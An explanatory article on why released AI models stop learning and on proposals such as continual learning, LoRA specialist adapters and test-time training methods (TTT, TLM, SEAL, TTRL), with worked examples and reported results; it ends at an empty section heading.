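# AI systems that keep learning after release and train specialist sub-models for new tasks

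## Why released models stop learning, and the proposals to change that

Continual learning means learning from a succession of tasks or data while retaining what was learned from earlier ones. Most AI models in public use don't learn this way, although people do it all the time. A company spends months training a large language model (a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece), then tests and releases it. The numbers inside the model then stay fixed, regardless of how many people use it or what they tell it. When the company wants new abilities, it trains a new version. Several research groups and companies want to remove this division between training and use. In some of their designs, the system trains a small add-on for each new task or document and stores it for later. In others, the main network keeps changing while people use it.

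### Weights, training and release

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic steps. Software turns the input (a sentence, an image) into numbers, and at each step the network multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next step. A large language model has billions of weights, which together determine what it does. The weights start out random.

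Training moves them somewhere useful. Write θ for all the weights together and L(θ) for the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on some batch of examples. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that in fact came next. The gradient, ∇L(θ), is the direction in which small changes to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and the training program takes a small step the opposite way:

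θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here η is the step size, usually a small fraction. This is gradient descent, and nearly all training repeats some version of it an enormous number of times. The first run, called pre-training, is very long and uses general text. Shorter runs follow, some of them on human ratings of the model's answers, to make the model behave as its developer wants.

When a company releases a model, it copies the finished weights to its servers or publishes them for download, and stops updating them. Engineers call such a model frozen. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) describe this as the standard way to use neural networks, with the weights changing in one phase and staying constant in another while people use or evaluate the network.

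Developers have decent reasons to freeze a model's weights at release. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer in the online AI publication Transformer, argues that if every user rating changed the weights, hostile users could easily teach a model to be racist, and enough updates from even well-meaning users would probably wear away its original training. Freezing also saves money, because one set of weights can serve millions of people at once, while storing and running a separate full copy for each of them would be very expensive. And a company tests one particular set of weights before release, so if the weights change, the test results no longer describe the model in use.

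Freezing a model also has drawbacks. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that a bigger training set can't remove them, because real-life data always contains cases nobody collected and the world keeps changing after collection stops. Developers deal with this mismatch between training data and real life by training the model further on data closer to its intended use. That works, but the company's engineers have to choose the data, set up the run and judge the result, so the model isn't learning on its own.

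### Catastrophic forgetting

The obvious remedy is to leave gradient descent running after release. The trouble with this shows up even in a network of two weights.

Suppose a network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A is to output 1 when the inputs are (1, 0), and task B is to output 0 when the inputs are (1, 1). Both weights start at 0, and the network trains on A first, with squared error as the loss. Because the second input is 0, w₂ stays at 0 while w₁ rises to 1, and the network then does A perfectly. Next, it trains on B alone. Its output for B is initially 1, which is too high by 1. Because both inputs are 1, gradient descent lowers both weights equally until they sum to 0, at (0.5, −0.5). The network now does B perfectly, but its output on A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

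This loss of an earlier ability through new training is called catastrophic forgetting. The network could have done both tasks, since the weights (1, −1) solve A and B exactly. Gradient descent did not find these weights because the loss for B contains no term for A, so nothing kept w₁ from changing.

The same toy example shows the trade-off between stability (keeping what the model has learned) and plasticity (being able to learn something new). Freezing both weights after training on A preserves A but makes B impossible to learn. Leaving both free lets the model learn B quickly, but at A's expense. Freezing only w₁ lets w₂ move to −1, and both tasks work, but this requires knowing that A depends on w₁ and not on w₂. In a network with billions of weights, where thousands of abilities share the same weights, nobody knows exactly which weights each ability depends on. A good deal of research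 on continual learning is about finding ways to estimate this, or to keep some of A's examples and mix them in with B's.

*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the general form of the continual learning problem. Tasks arrive in order, each with its own data and loss. At step k the learner has all of task k's data and little or none from earlier tasks, but the goal is still a low total loss over all k tasks.

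According to a survey by Hou and colleagues, Luo and colleagues found that language models lost domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension as fine-tuning went on, and that the losses grew with model size between 1 and 7 billion weights. That range is narrow and far below the size of the largest models, so the result can't settle whether scale makes forgetting worse in general. The survey also describes work by Zheng and colleagues, who found that part of the measured forgetting was "spurious": the knowledge was still in the network but was no longer connected to the task. Freezing the network's bottom layers largely prevented this. A lower test score after an update can therefore mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the model has stopped retrieving it, and the two problems need different repairs.

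According to Hou and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues trained models of 405 million and 10 billion weights on new bodies of text with almost no loss of performance on the old ones. They did this by raising the step size again at the start and mixing in a small share of the original data. Transformer's claim that developers must retrain a model on everything it already learned plus the new material is therefore too strong. But the method takes careful engineering and a large new collection of text, so it doesn't help much with a model that has to learn from whatever one user types.

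Networks that keep learning can also lose the ability to learn, a problem that has had less attention than forgetting. Dohare and colleagues trained standard networks on long sequences of tasks made from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and on reinforcement-learning problems, where a program learns by trial, error and reward. The networks gradually got worse at learning new tasks, until they did no better than a shallow network, which lacks the stacked layers that make deep learning powerful. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), describes ImageNet experiments with thousands of tasks. A system meant to run for years would also have to learn a great many tasks, and a method that fully protected its old knowledge could still leave it unable to learn new ones.

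### Where new knowledge can go

Someone who wants a released model to handle something new can put the new material in text the model reads, in a separate set of weights, or in the model's own shared weights.

The easiest way to teach a released model something new is to give it text. A language model given a few worked examples in its prompt will often continue the pattern correctly, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020. Prompts can now be very long, with an upper end of one to two million tokens (word pieces) according to Transformer. For anything that must outlast the conversation, the software around the model keeps a notes file or a database and pastes the relevant parts back into the prompt. This is how chatbots seem to remember users. A new note works immediately, a person can read or delete it, and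 it doesn't change the model for anyone else.

The notes approach can also fail when a model gives irrelevant notes too much weight. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay in favour of the approach, reports that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, treated notes at the start of its context as important even when they were irrelevant. Given an unrelated note about an apple, Kimi always mentioned it, while Claude ignored it. The essay predicts that better handling of notes and long contexts will make this kind of "continual learning" quite useful over 2026 and 2027. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* supports the approach with an analogy to aeroplanes. Engineers achieved human flight with engines and large fixed wings, without copying flapping, so good enough notes around a frozen model might be sufficient without any change to the weights. The same essay concedes that everything such a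 system retains is stored outside the model.

The next possibility is a specialist, a small set of added weights made for one task, domain or document, with the base model left frozen underneath. The commonest kind is the LoRA adapter (LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation). Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. Take one such matrix, W₀. Training on a new task in the ordinary way would change every entry in it. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

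W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

Suppose W₀ has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, and the rank r is 16. Then A has 16 rows and 4096 columns, and B has 4096 rows and 16 columns. A reduces the 4096 input numbers to 16, and B turns those 16 into 4096 outputs. The constant α scales the addition. B normally starts at zero, so an untrained adapter changes nothing. Gradient descent then adjusts only A and B.

A and B have 16 × 4096 entries each, for a total of 131,072 trainable numbers, while W₀ has 4096 × 4096, or about 16.8 million. The pair is 0.8% of the size of the matrix it modifies. An adapter for a model with 32 layers and four adapted matrices of this size in each would need 128 such pairs. That is about 16.8 million numbers, or some 34 megabytes at two bytes each. This agrees with Transformer's comparison of an adapter to one short iPhone video, and it is small enough that planning to store thousands of adapters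 is reasonable.

Because B and A are so thin, BA can change the matrix's output along only 16 directions out of 4096, however long the training runs. This is often enough, because adapting a model to a new format or subject seems to need only a modest adjustment to what it already does, but it may not be enough for a big change of skill. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, and remarks that turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of notes.

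A LoRA adapter can still cause forgetting, but the forgetting is reversible. W₀ never changes, so removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. While the adapter is in place, the combined matrix W can do worse on old tasks, just as (0.5, −0.5) did in the toy example. A system with several adapters also needs a way to choose which ones to load, a problem that a single network doesn't have.

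The remaining option is to change the shared weights themselves. This is the only approach that puts new knowledge in the same place as the old, where the network can in principle combine the two freely, and it passes both the benefits and the mistakes on to every user. At least one company, Cursor, already does a version of this. It makes a code editor with AI built in, and it updates the model behind its Tab autocomplete feature from its users' behaviour. Khurram Javed, a reinforcement-learning researcher, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that, as far as he understands it, Cursor collects data from a very large number of users and then makes one update from the whole batch. Averaging over so many people keeps any single example from damaging the model, but a user who wants to teach it something particular has to compete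 with everybody else, which Javed thinks is very inefficient. Most learners have only a single stream of experience, so they can't average over many users. Javed thinks that naively updating the model on one example at a time would destroy what it knew before.

### Learners released unfinished

Proposals for merging training and use vary widely in how detailed they are. Some are only a company's aim, while others have equations and published experiments for part of the design.

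Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave the best-known statement of the case for learning after release in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that the term "artificial general intelligence" suggests a finished mind that can do every job on the day it arrives, and that pre-training reinforced this idea by improving models at more or less everything at once. By that standard, he said, a human being isn't a general intelligence either, since people lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn what they need as they go. Sutskever would instead build something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", which learns very quickly but doesn't know much yet, and release it to learn a job such as programming or medicine by trial and error. Patel added that copies working in different jobs could combine what they learned in a way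 people can't, producing one model able to do all those jobs even if no copy ever improved its own learning algorithm.

When Patel asked how a machine could learn this way, Sutskever declined to say. He said he has opinions, but that this is one of the machine learning ideas that aren't discussed freely now. He did argue that some method exists. Evolution might explain why people are so good at walking or seeing, because their ancestors did both for hundreds of millions of years. It can't explain in the same way why people learn mathematics or programming from so few examples, because neither existed until recently. So humans probably have a better general learning procedure, and machines should be able to do what brains do. He added that neurons may do more computing than people think, which could make the procedure a lot harder to copy. This is a decent argument that such learning is possible,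 but it doesn't describe a method engineers could build.

Jerry Tworek, who left OpenAI in January 2026 after seven years there, has a company at a similar stage, Core Automation. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that it was looking for $500 million to $1 billion to build models that learn continuously from experience and need 100 times less data. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, the firm says it is developing learning algorithms that go beyond pre-training and reinforcement learning, and designs that scale better than the transformer, the network type behind today's language models. It also wants to start by automating its own research. Neither article describes an algorithm or a result, so the hundredfold figure is a target that can't yet be checked.

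### A controller for learning

Dupoux and colleagues at Meta, New York University, Berkeley and the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales in Paris do describe a design, based on studies of how children and animals learn. It divides learning into two kinds. System A learns by observation. It takes in data, hides part of it, and adjusts its weights to predict the hidden part, as in pre-training a language model. System B learns by acting, and looks for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that brings the most reward over time. Their example is a child learning to walk. Infants roll and crawl before they take anything like a step, rather than starting by copying how adults move.

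Learning from observation scales to huge amounts of data, but it has trouble telling causes from coincidences and provides no way to choose what to observe next. Learning from action can identify causes and find new solutions, but it takes a very large number of attempts. In animals, the two help each other. A model of the world built from observation lets the animal try out actions in its head, and acting gives it more informative things to observe. By contrast, engineers train today's language models on observation for months and on action afterwards, in a fixed order that they settled on by trial and error.

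The new part of the proposal is System M, a controller that would take over the engineers' decisions. It receives a handful of summary signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty or (in a robot) energy level, rather than sights, sounds or words. In response, it opens and closes connections between A and B, or between either of them and a store of past episodes, and switches between learning mode and plain use. Formally, it is a policy π(aᵐ | sᵐ) that picks a meta-action aᵐ given an internal meta-state sᵐ. The proposal's most vivid biological example is sleep, when the brain shuts off the senses and the muscles while the learning systems go on working through stored memories. A machine might likewise go offline at intervals and retrain on what it had recently encountered.

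The controller that runs all this learning, System M, would not learn during the system's life. Dupoux and colleagues propose that its core policy be fixed, as if by evolution. An outer process would search for a good System M, together with good starting states for A and B, and an inner process would let each candidate learn over its lifetime. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* describes the outer process as running over millions of simulated lifetimes and rewarding agents that learn quickly and robustly in unpredictable surroundings. That would take an enormous amount of computation, because each trial is an entire learning history rather than a single training step.

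Systems A and B have standard equations and many working examples. Pieces of System M exist separately, such as methods that pick the most informative data to learn from or replay the experiences with the largest prediction errors, but the whole system does not exist. Dupoux and colleagues call it "a blueprint, a conceptual sketch". They do not specify the full list of signals and circuits, and they report no experiment with the three parts working together.

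### A model assembled for each task

François Chollet, who wrote the Keras software library and designed the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, starts from a harsher view of present models. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he compares a trained network to a static database, which is filled during training and can only be retrieved from afterwards. He grants that language models seem to pick up skills from examples in the prompt, but holds that they are fetching small programs memorised in training and applying them again. He thinks they can't combine those programs into new ones on the spot.

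Chollet's alternative, often called a meta-learner, is a system that builds the right model for each task. It would rely on program synthesis, which means searching through possible programs for one that fits a set of input–output examples. A neural network trained to sort lists of five numbers needs a lot of data, still makes mistakes, and must be retrained for lists of ten, while a sorting program takes a few lines and works on lists of any length. Networks are better at tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, where thousands of lines of hand-written rules might reach 90% accuracy and a small network easily does better. Chollet therefore wants to combine networks for perception and intuition with discrete programs for exact reasoning. For a new task, the system would recombine robust components from a shared library, which would grow from the experience of every running copy.

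Program synthesis already works, but Chollet acknowledges that for now it finds only very short programs, because the number of candidates grows explosively as the target program gets longer. He hopes that networks trained on millions of successful searches will learn to guide new searches, much as a programmer considers a few approaches and ignores the rest, and he expects interest in this to grow over the next 10 to 20 years. The self-growing library is also a prediction, and the chapter gives no algorithm for deciding what goes into it.

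Some of Chollet's evidence against current models is now weaker. He discounts the success of OpenAI's o3 model on the first ARC-AGI test partly because it cost tens of thousands of dollars of computing per puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has since verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 52 cents a puzzle. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model with frozen weights can only retrieve what it learned in training, at least on puzzles of that kind. But it doesn't affect his point about accumulation, because when the session ends, such a model still loses whatever it worked out while solving a puzzle, unless something outside the model records it.

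### Agents that learn from their own experience

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, rejects the idea that learning should be a separate phase. He and his former student Javed left John Carmack's company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that the lab aims to develop intelligence from experience instead of large data sets, with much less computing.

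The reasoning behind it is what Javed calls the big world hypothesis. In the version that Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, gives in its notice of a 2023 seminar, for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best course of action and has to rely on approximations. A good approximation fits the part of the world the agent is in, so the agent needs a new one when it moves on or the world changes. If the hypothesis is right, no amount of training before release can remove the need to keep learning afterward.

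Sonya Huang of Sequoia raised the natural objection in the Sequoia Capital interview that several self-driving car companies have trained mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed answered that engineers built those simulators, found where they differed from real roads, and fixed them over several rounds, so the engineers were doing the continual learning. That's a fair reply, but it also suggests that training a model and then freezing it evidently works when a task is valuable enough to pay for the engineers. The case for continual learning is stronger for the many tasks that nobody will build a simulator for.

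*The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk Sutton gave at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, describes the design. All of the system's components learn continually, it forms its own abstractions, and it learns a separate step size for each weight. In the formula for gradient descent, the single η becomes ηᵢ for each weight wᵢ. In the two-weight network from earlier, if η₁ has become tiny because w₁ already does something useful, and η₂ is still large, then training on B moves w₂ nearly to −1 and hardly changes w₁, so the network retains what it learned from A. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and regards these learned step sizes as half of the cure.

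The other half deals with the loss of plasticity. Ordinary training randomizes a network's weights only at the start, and that randomness is lost as training continues. Continual backpropagation, the algorithm from Dohare and colleagues, uses ordinary gradient descent but repeatedly gives a few little-used units new random weights. Most of these units never become useful, but some do, and gradient descent builds on them.

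Oak's proposed method for forming abstractions is more speculative. A talk notice from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, lists five steps: create a feature, pose the subproblem of achieving it, learn to solve the subproblem, learn a model of what the solution leads to, and plan with that model. For example, a household robot might create the feature "the kettle is full", practise filling the kettle, learn how long this takes and where it will be standing afterwards, and then treat filling the kettle as a single step in its plans.

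Of all the proposals, this one has the most published work behind it, but that work covers only part of the idea. Continual backpropagation is an existing algorithm with results on image and reinforcement-learning problems, but not on large language models. Sutton and Javed hope to combine it with learned step sizes at scale in the next couple of years. Javed says the combined system could not be added to an existing model, because the step sizes have to develop along with the weights from the beginning. Their target is a trillion-weight mind that runs on 20 watts, about what a brain uses. Javed says this is impossible with current technology, because just holding that many numbers in memory would probably take more power.

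Sutton also told Sequoia that no system in the field has learned a model of the world and then planned with it. Dupoux and colleagues would disagree, since they cite MuZero and Dreamer, game-playing agents that do both. Javed's narrower version of the claim is easier to defend, because those agents predict what happens a moment ahead and don't plan with abstractions they discovered themselves.

### How hard the problem is

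In June 2025 Patel published a blog post that called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" for language models, one he didn't expect anyone to solve within the next few years. He told Sutskever that a researcher teaches a junior colleague by talking with them, showing them code, and showing them how to think about a problem. No one has to design a checkable reward for each stage of that training, but someone has to do so for every skill a model is taught. If that remains true, even a model with great raw ability will be a poor substitute for an employee who has been in the job for six months.

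Two people at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, have been much more optimistic. Transformer quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in August that there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". He is quoted without the evidence, so outsiders can judge the remark only by his position. He sees unpublished results, but he also has a product to sell. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, went further and predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

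Much of the disagreement is over what would count as a solution. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks that scaling up present systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning as a by-product, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that models would transform the world even without continual learning. Someone who agrees with them can accept better notes and longer contexts as a solution, or do without one, but Javed can't. Asked in the Sequoia Capital interview whether the obstacle was merely one of deployment and data privacy, he replied that it was "absolutely an algorithmic gap": no one has a dependable way to update a large model from a single stream of experience without damaging what it knows.

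Douglas's forecast looks unlikely to come true by that stricter standard, with less than three months of 2026 left. Sutton said in an interview this year that the weights of language-model assistants never change while they run, and Hou and colleagues, surveying the field in August, treat agents that keep improving after release as something yet to be built. Whether the forecast meets the looser standard is harder to judge. AI agents now routinely use notes, memory files and stored skills, but Douglas never said what would satisfy him.

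## Training a specialist from the task at hand

In test-time training, a system changes some of its weights after a request arrives and before it answers. Suppose an accountant gives a language model four invoices with their bookkeeping codes and asks for the code of a fifth. An ordinary model reads the four examples in its prompt and answers. A system with test-time training first turns the four invoices into training data. It attaches a fresh LoRA adapter to the frozen base model, takes somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred gradient steps on the adapter alone, and then answers with the adapter in place. If D(x) is the small data set that the system builds from request x, the weights behind the answer are

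θₓ = arg min over θ of Σ L(d; θ), summed over the items d in D(x)

The search starts from the base model's weights and stops early, so θₓ stays close to them.

The idea is older than language models. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) traces it to work from 1992 on learners that adjust themselves after seeing the test input. In 2020, Sun and colleagues applied it to image classifiers to help them classify pictures unlike those in their training set.

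D(x) is the hard part because training needs a target to compare each output with, and nobody supplies one while the system is in use. The system has to derive the target from the request itself or from its own answers. The source of the target largely determines what the specialist can learn and how the training can go wrong.

### Worked examples

A specialist is easiest to train when the request already contains solved examples. Akyürek and colleagues at MIT worked mainly on Chollet's ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after", that all follow one hidden rule. The solver then gets a new "before" grid and has two attempts to produce the "after" grid with every cell correct.

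With three pairs, Akyürek and colleagues used leave-one-out training: they put pairs 1 and 2 in the prompt as examples and trained the adapter to produce the answer to pair 3, then repeated this with pair 2 and then pair 1 as the hidden pair. Every exercise has the same form as the real question, so the adapter practises finding a rule from examples and applying it to a new grid. The more obvious method, training the adapter to turn each "before" into its "after", only teaches the model three grids.

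Three exercises are still too few, so the system makes more by shuffling the order of the examples and by rotating, flipping or recolouring all the grids in an exercise in the same way. A rule such as "extend each line to the edge" also holds after a rotation, so the right answer is still known. This yields up to 250 exercises per puzzle, and the adapter trains on each one twice. The system then answers several rotated and flipped versions of the real question, undoes the transformation on each answer, and chooses its two attempts by vote. The whole process took about 12 hours for 100 puzzles on one A100 graphics processor, or about seven minutes per puzzle.

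On the 400 public validation puzzles, an 8-billion-weight model's score rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. Part of that gain came from the voting, which the baseline did not use. The model had also already trained on a large set of synthetic puzzles of the same kind, so the adapter mostly improved a skill the model already had. Starting from another group's puzzle model raised the score to 53.0%, and adding that group's program-synthesis system raised it to about 62%, slightly above the average person's 60.2%. The same combination scored only 47.5% on the official hidden puzzles.

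Akyürek and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time, using a 1-billion-weight model and 80 of the puzzles. Without the rotations and other transformations, the system solved 16 fewer puzzles, a drop of 55%. It solved 11 fewer when trained on plain input–output pairs, and 7 fewer when all the puzzles shared one adapter instead of each having its own. The last result is decent evidence for specialists, at least where the tasks look alike but have conflicting rules.

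Akyürek and colleagues also tried 27 written tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, with ten solved examples for each. Accuracy averaged 50.5% with the examples in the prompt and 57.8% after test-time training. On these tasks, a shared adapter did better than separate ones, probably because the instructions make it clear which task is which, and because practice at ordering five objects also helps with ordering three. Results varied widely between tasks. Accuracy rose a lot on matching brackets but fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on evaluating true-or-false expressions. The researchers suggest that the method suits tasks with a regular pattern and does little for step-by-step calculation, though they call the question open.

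Frozen models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro have since far exceeded these ARC scores. Akyürek and colleagues chose their training settings using 80 of the validation puzzles, and the base models' pre-training data may have included some of the public puzzles. The experiment still shows that a small model can benefit more from a handful of examples when it is trained on them than when they are only included in its prompt.

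### The text of the request

Most requests don't come with solved examples, but they all contain text, and a language model can train on that text by predicting it, as in pre-training. This is the signal in TLM, the method of Hu and colleagues' *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (2025). The loss is the perplexity of the input. For a text of T tokens it is

P(x) = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

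TLM takes a stream of unlabelled questions from a field such as medicine and trains a LoRA adapter to lower the model's perplexity on them. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as though it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. TLM puts more weight on texts with high perplexity, since the model has little to learn from text it already predicts well. Hu and colleagues report that TLM improves on the original models by at least 20% when adapting them to a specialised field.

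It is a little surprising that this works, because the loss contains no term for the answer. The adapter could get better at predicting the text of medical questions without getting better at answering them. The argument for the method is that the model uses the same weights for both, so adjusting to a field's vocabulary and phrasing should also improve its answers in that field. I expect this to help much more with unfamiliar language than with missing facts.

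Other experiments fit this reading fairly well. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on an encyclopedia passage and then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text. Accuracy rose only from 32.7% to 33.5%. In the BIG-Bench Hard experiments, adding the inputs to the loss lowered the average from 57.8% to 55.9%. *Agentic-TTT* (Lu and Kankanhalli, 2026) ran several methods on one mixed stream of tasks. TLM raised accuracy on questions about long documents from 10% to 87% but left accuracy unchanged on six of the other seven kinds of task.

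### Study notes the model writes

Zweiger and colleagues built SEAL (self-adapting language models), a system in which a model rewrites a passage as training data, much as a student rewrites a chapter as notes to remember it. If a passage says that a bridge opened in 1931 after six years of work, the model might write that construction began around 1925, that the bridge did not exist in 1920, and that 1931 was its opening year. The system then trains an adapter on these sentences. Because they state the fact in several forms, a later question is more likely to match one of them.

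Zweiger and colleagues call such a piece of training material a self-edit. Any language model can write one if asked, but it may not write good ones, because nothing in its earlier training rewarded text for being useful to train on. SEAL therefore has two loops. In the inner loop the model reads a passage C, writes a self-edit SE, and trains on it:

θ′ ← SFT(θ, SE)

SFT (supervised fine-tuning) is ordinary gradient descent on given text. The outer loop tests the updated model θ′ on questions about the passage, without showing it the passage, and uses the score as the reward for that self-edit. Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms proved unstable, so Zweiger and colleagues used a simpler one. The model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The system tries each self-edit in three separate training runs and keeps the best of the five. The model then trains on the 50 selected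 self-edits, which makes it more likely to write similar ones, and the process repeats once.

The experiment tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on 974 questions about 200 passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The first column below gives accuracy when the model learned one passage at a time, and the second when it learned all 200 in a single run.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
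|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

So a model can learn to write better study material for itself than a much larger model writes for it. It is less clear how much of this is due to the outer loop. Zweiger and colleagues also asked the untrained model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways, and that alone gave 49.4%, more than SEAL achieved with its usual instruction. Two rounds of the outer loop then raised it to 55.6%. The training raised scores by about 6 to 11 points with every instruction they tried, but a better-worded instruction raised them by about as much.

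SEAL can also choose how to train. For ARC puzzles, its self-edit specifies which transformations to use, the step size, and the number of passes through the exercises. Of the configurations that the trained model proposed, 72.5% led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before the outer loop. The 72.5% comes from five attempts at each of eight puzzles. Zweiger and colleagues picked those eight because a configuration designed by people was known to solve them, so the result doesn't measure the success rate on puzzles in general. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, a follow-up from 2026, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, but that paper and SEAL both restrict self-edits to training data and settings that a fixed procedure then applies.

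SEAL has two practical drawbacks. Its outer loop needs passages that come with questions and answers, so someone still has to supply labels, though only before the system goes into use and for different passages from those it later learns. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own test questions while the passage is still in its context, but they have not tested this. The outer loop also takes a lot of computation. Each round took 750 small training runs and about six hours on two H100 processors.

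The base model can understand these passages well when they are in its prompt. For one short document, leaving it in the prompt is simpler and more accurate than training it into the weights. Training makes more sense when the material is too long for any prompt or when the system will need it repeatedly.

### Majority votes

A bare maths problem has no examples and no passage to study. The system can still sample many answers to it and see which comes up most. People had long used such votes to choose a final answer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used them as a training signal. (The name is short for test-time reinforcement learning.)

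For each question, the model produces 64 solutions. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most frequent as a provisional label. Training uses 32 of the solutions, each with a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded solutions more likely. The system samples again with the updated model and takes a new vote, so the labels can improve along with the model.

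For each benchmark, Zuo and colleagues trained a model once on all the questions, without the answers, and then tested it on the same questions. The resulting model was a specialist for a whole test rather than a single problem. On AIME 2024, a difficult American school contest, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's share of correct answers rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mixed problems, it rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, close to its score after training on the true answers. Other model families improved less. On AIME, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights rose from 4.6% to 10.0%, and one Mistral model fell from 0.8% to zero.

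The trained models did better than the original model's majority vote, even though majority votes were their only training signal. On a set of AMC problems (an easier contest), a 1.5-billion-weight model's single answers after training scored on average more than 20 points higher than its initial majority vote. This is probably because the problems share methods, so practice on the ones where the vote was right improves the answers to others, which makes the next round of votes more accurate.

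Wrong votes also do less harm than it might seem, because most of the individual rewards can still be correct. On AIME, the majority answer was right only 37% of the time at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. For example, if the correct answer is 15 and ten samples contain three 12s, one 15 and six different other wrong answers, the vote picks 12. The three 12s wrongly get a reward and the 15 wrongly gets none, but the other six answers correctly get none, so six of the ten rewards are right. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit", and it happens mostly when a model is so weak on a problem that its errors are scattered.

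Problems arise when many samples make the same error. Suppose that six of the ten samples give 12 and four give 15, and the correct answer is again 15. Every reward is then wrong, because the six mistaken solutions get 1 and the four correct ones get 0. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, here 0.6, so it makes the solutions that give 12 more likely and those that give 15 less likely.

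In a toy model of this process, a single number z sets the probability of giving the wrong answer, 12, as p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with 15 as the only alternative. The expected reward is p, and its gradient is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at p = 0.60. With a step size of 1, the probability of answering 12 rises from 60% to 66% after one step, then to 70%, then to 75%. The vote becomes more lopsided with each step, and without an outside check this looks like growing confidence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle and proposes correcting it by verifying answers with a tool.

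*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways that a vote can be wrong. The model's most probable answer may be right but lose the vote by chance, and this error becomes exponentially less likely as the sample grows. Or the most probable answer may itself be wrong, in which case taking more samples makes the vote more likely to select it. If the model answers 12 with probability 0.6 and the correct answer, 15, with probability 0.4, then 15 wins about 25% of votes with 11 samples but only about 2% with 101. Without outside information, the system generally can't tell a confident mistake from a confident correct answer.

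Wang and colleagues also reran TTRL on five small models and six benchmarks. They reported the final version of each model rather than the best one, because in real use nobody would know when to stop training. By my count of their results, TTRL ended above the untrained model in 23 of the 30 cases and below it in four, and the other three runs collapsed. Of the runs that finished, the worst was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, which fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. Their own method makes gentler updates when the vote is close, and it matched or beat the best rival in 24 of the 30 cases. Like TTRL, it can't correct a wrong majority, and they don't claim that it can.

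Other proposals try to be more selective about which votes to trust. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) gives positive labels only when agreement is strong, and otherwise mainly penalizes answers that seem wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that keeping only the winning answer discards the information in the minority answers, which sometimes include the right one on hard problems. Requiring a strong majority would prevent training on the six-to-four vote, but the model would still learn from a wrong answer that won nine to one.

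All this suggests that agreement works best for making a model consistent at things it can already sometimes do, since a vote can't supply a fact that the model lacks. When Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty, a 1.5-billion-weight model gained 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest. In their tests on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse, falling from 29.1% to 27.7%.

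### Problems with a reliable checker

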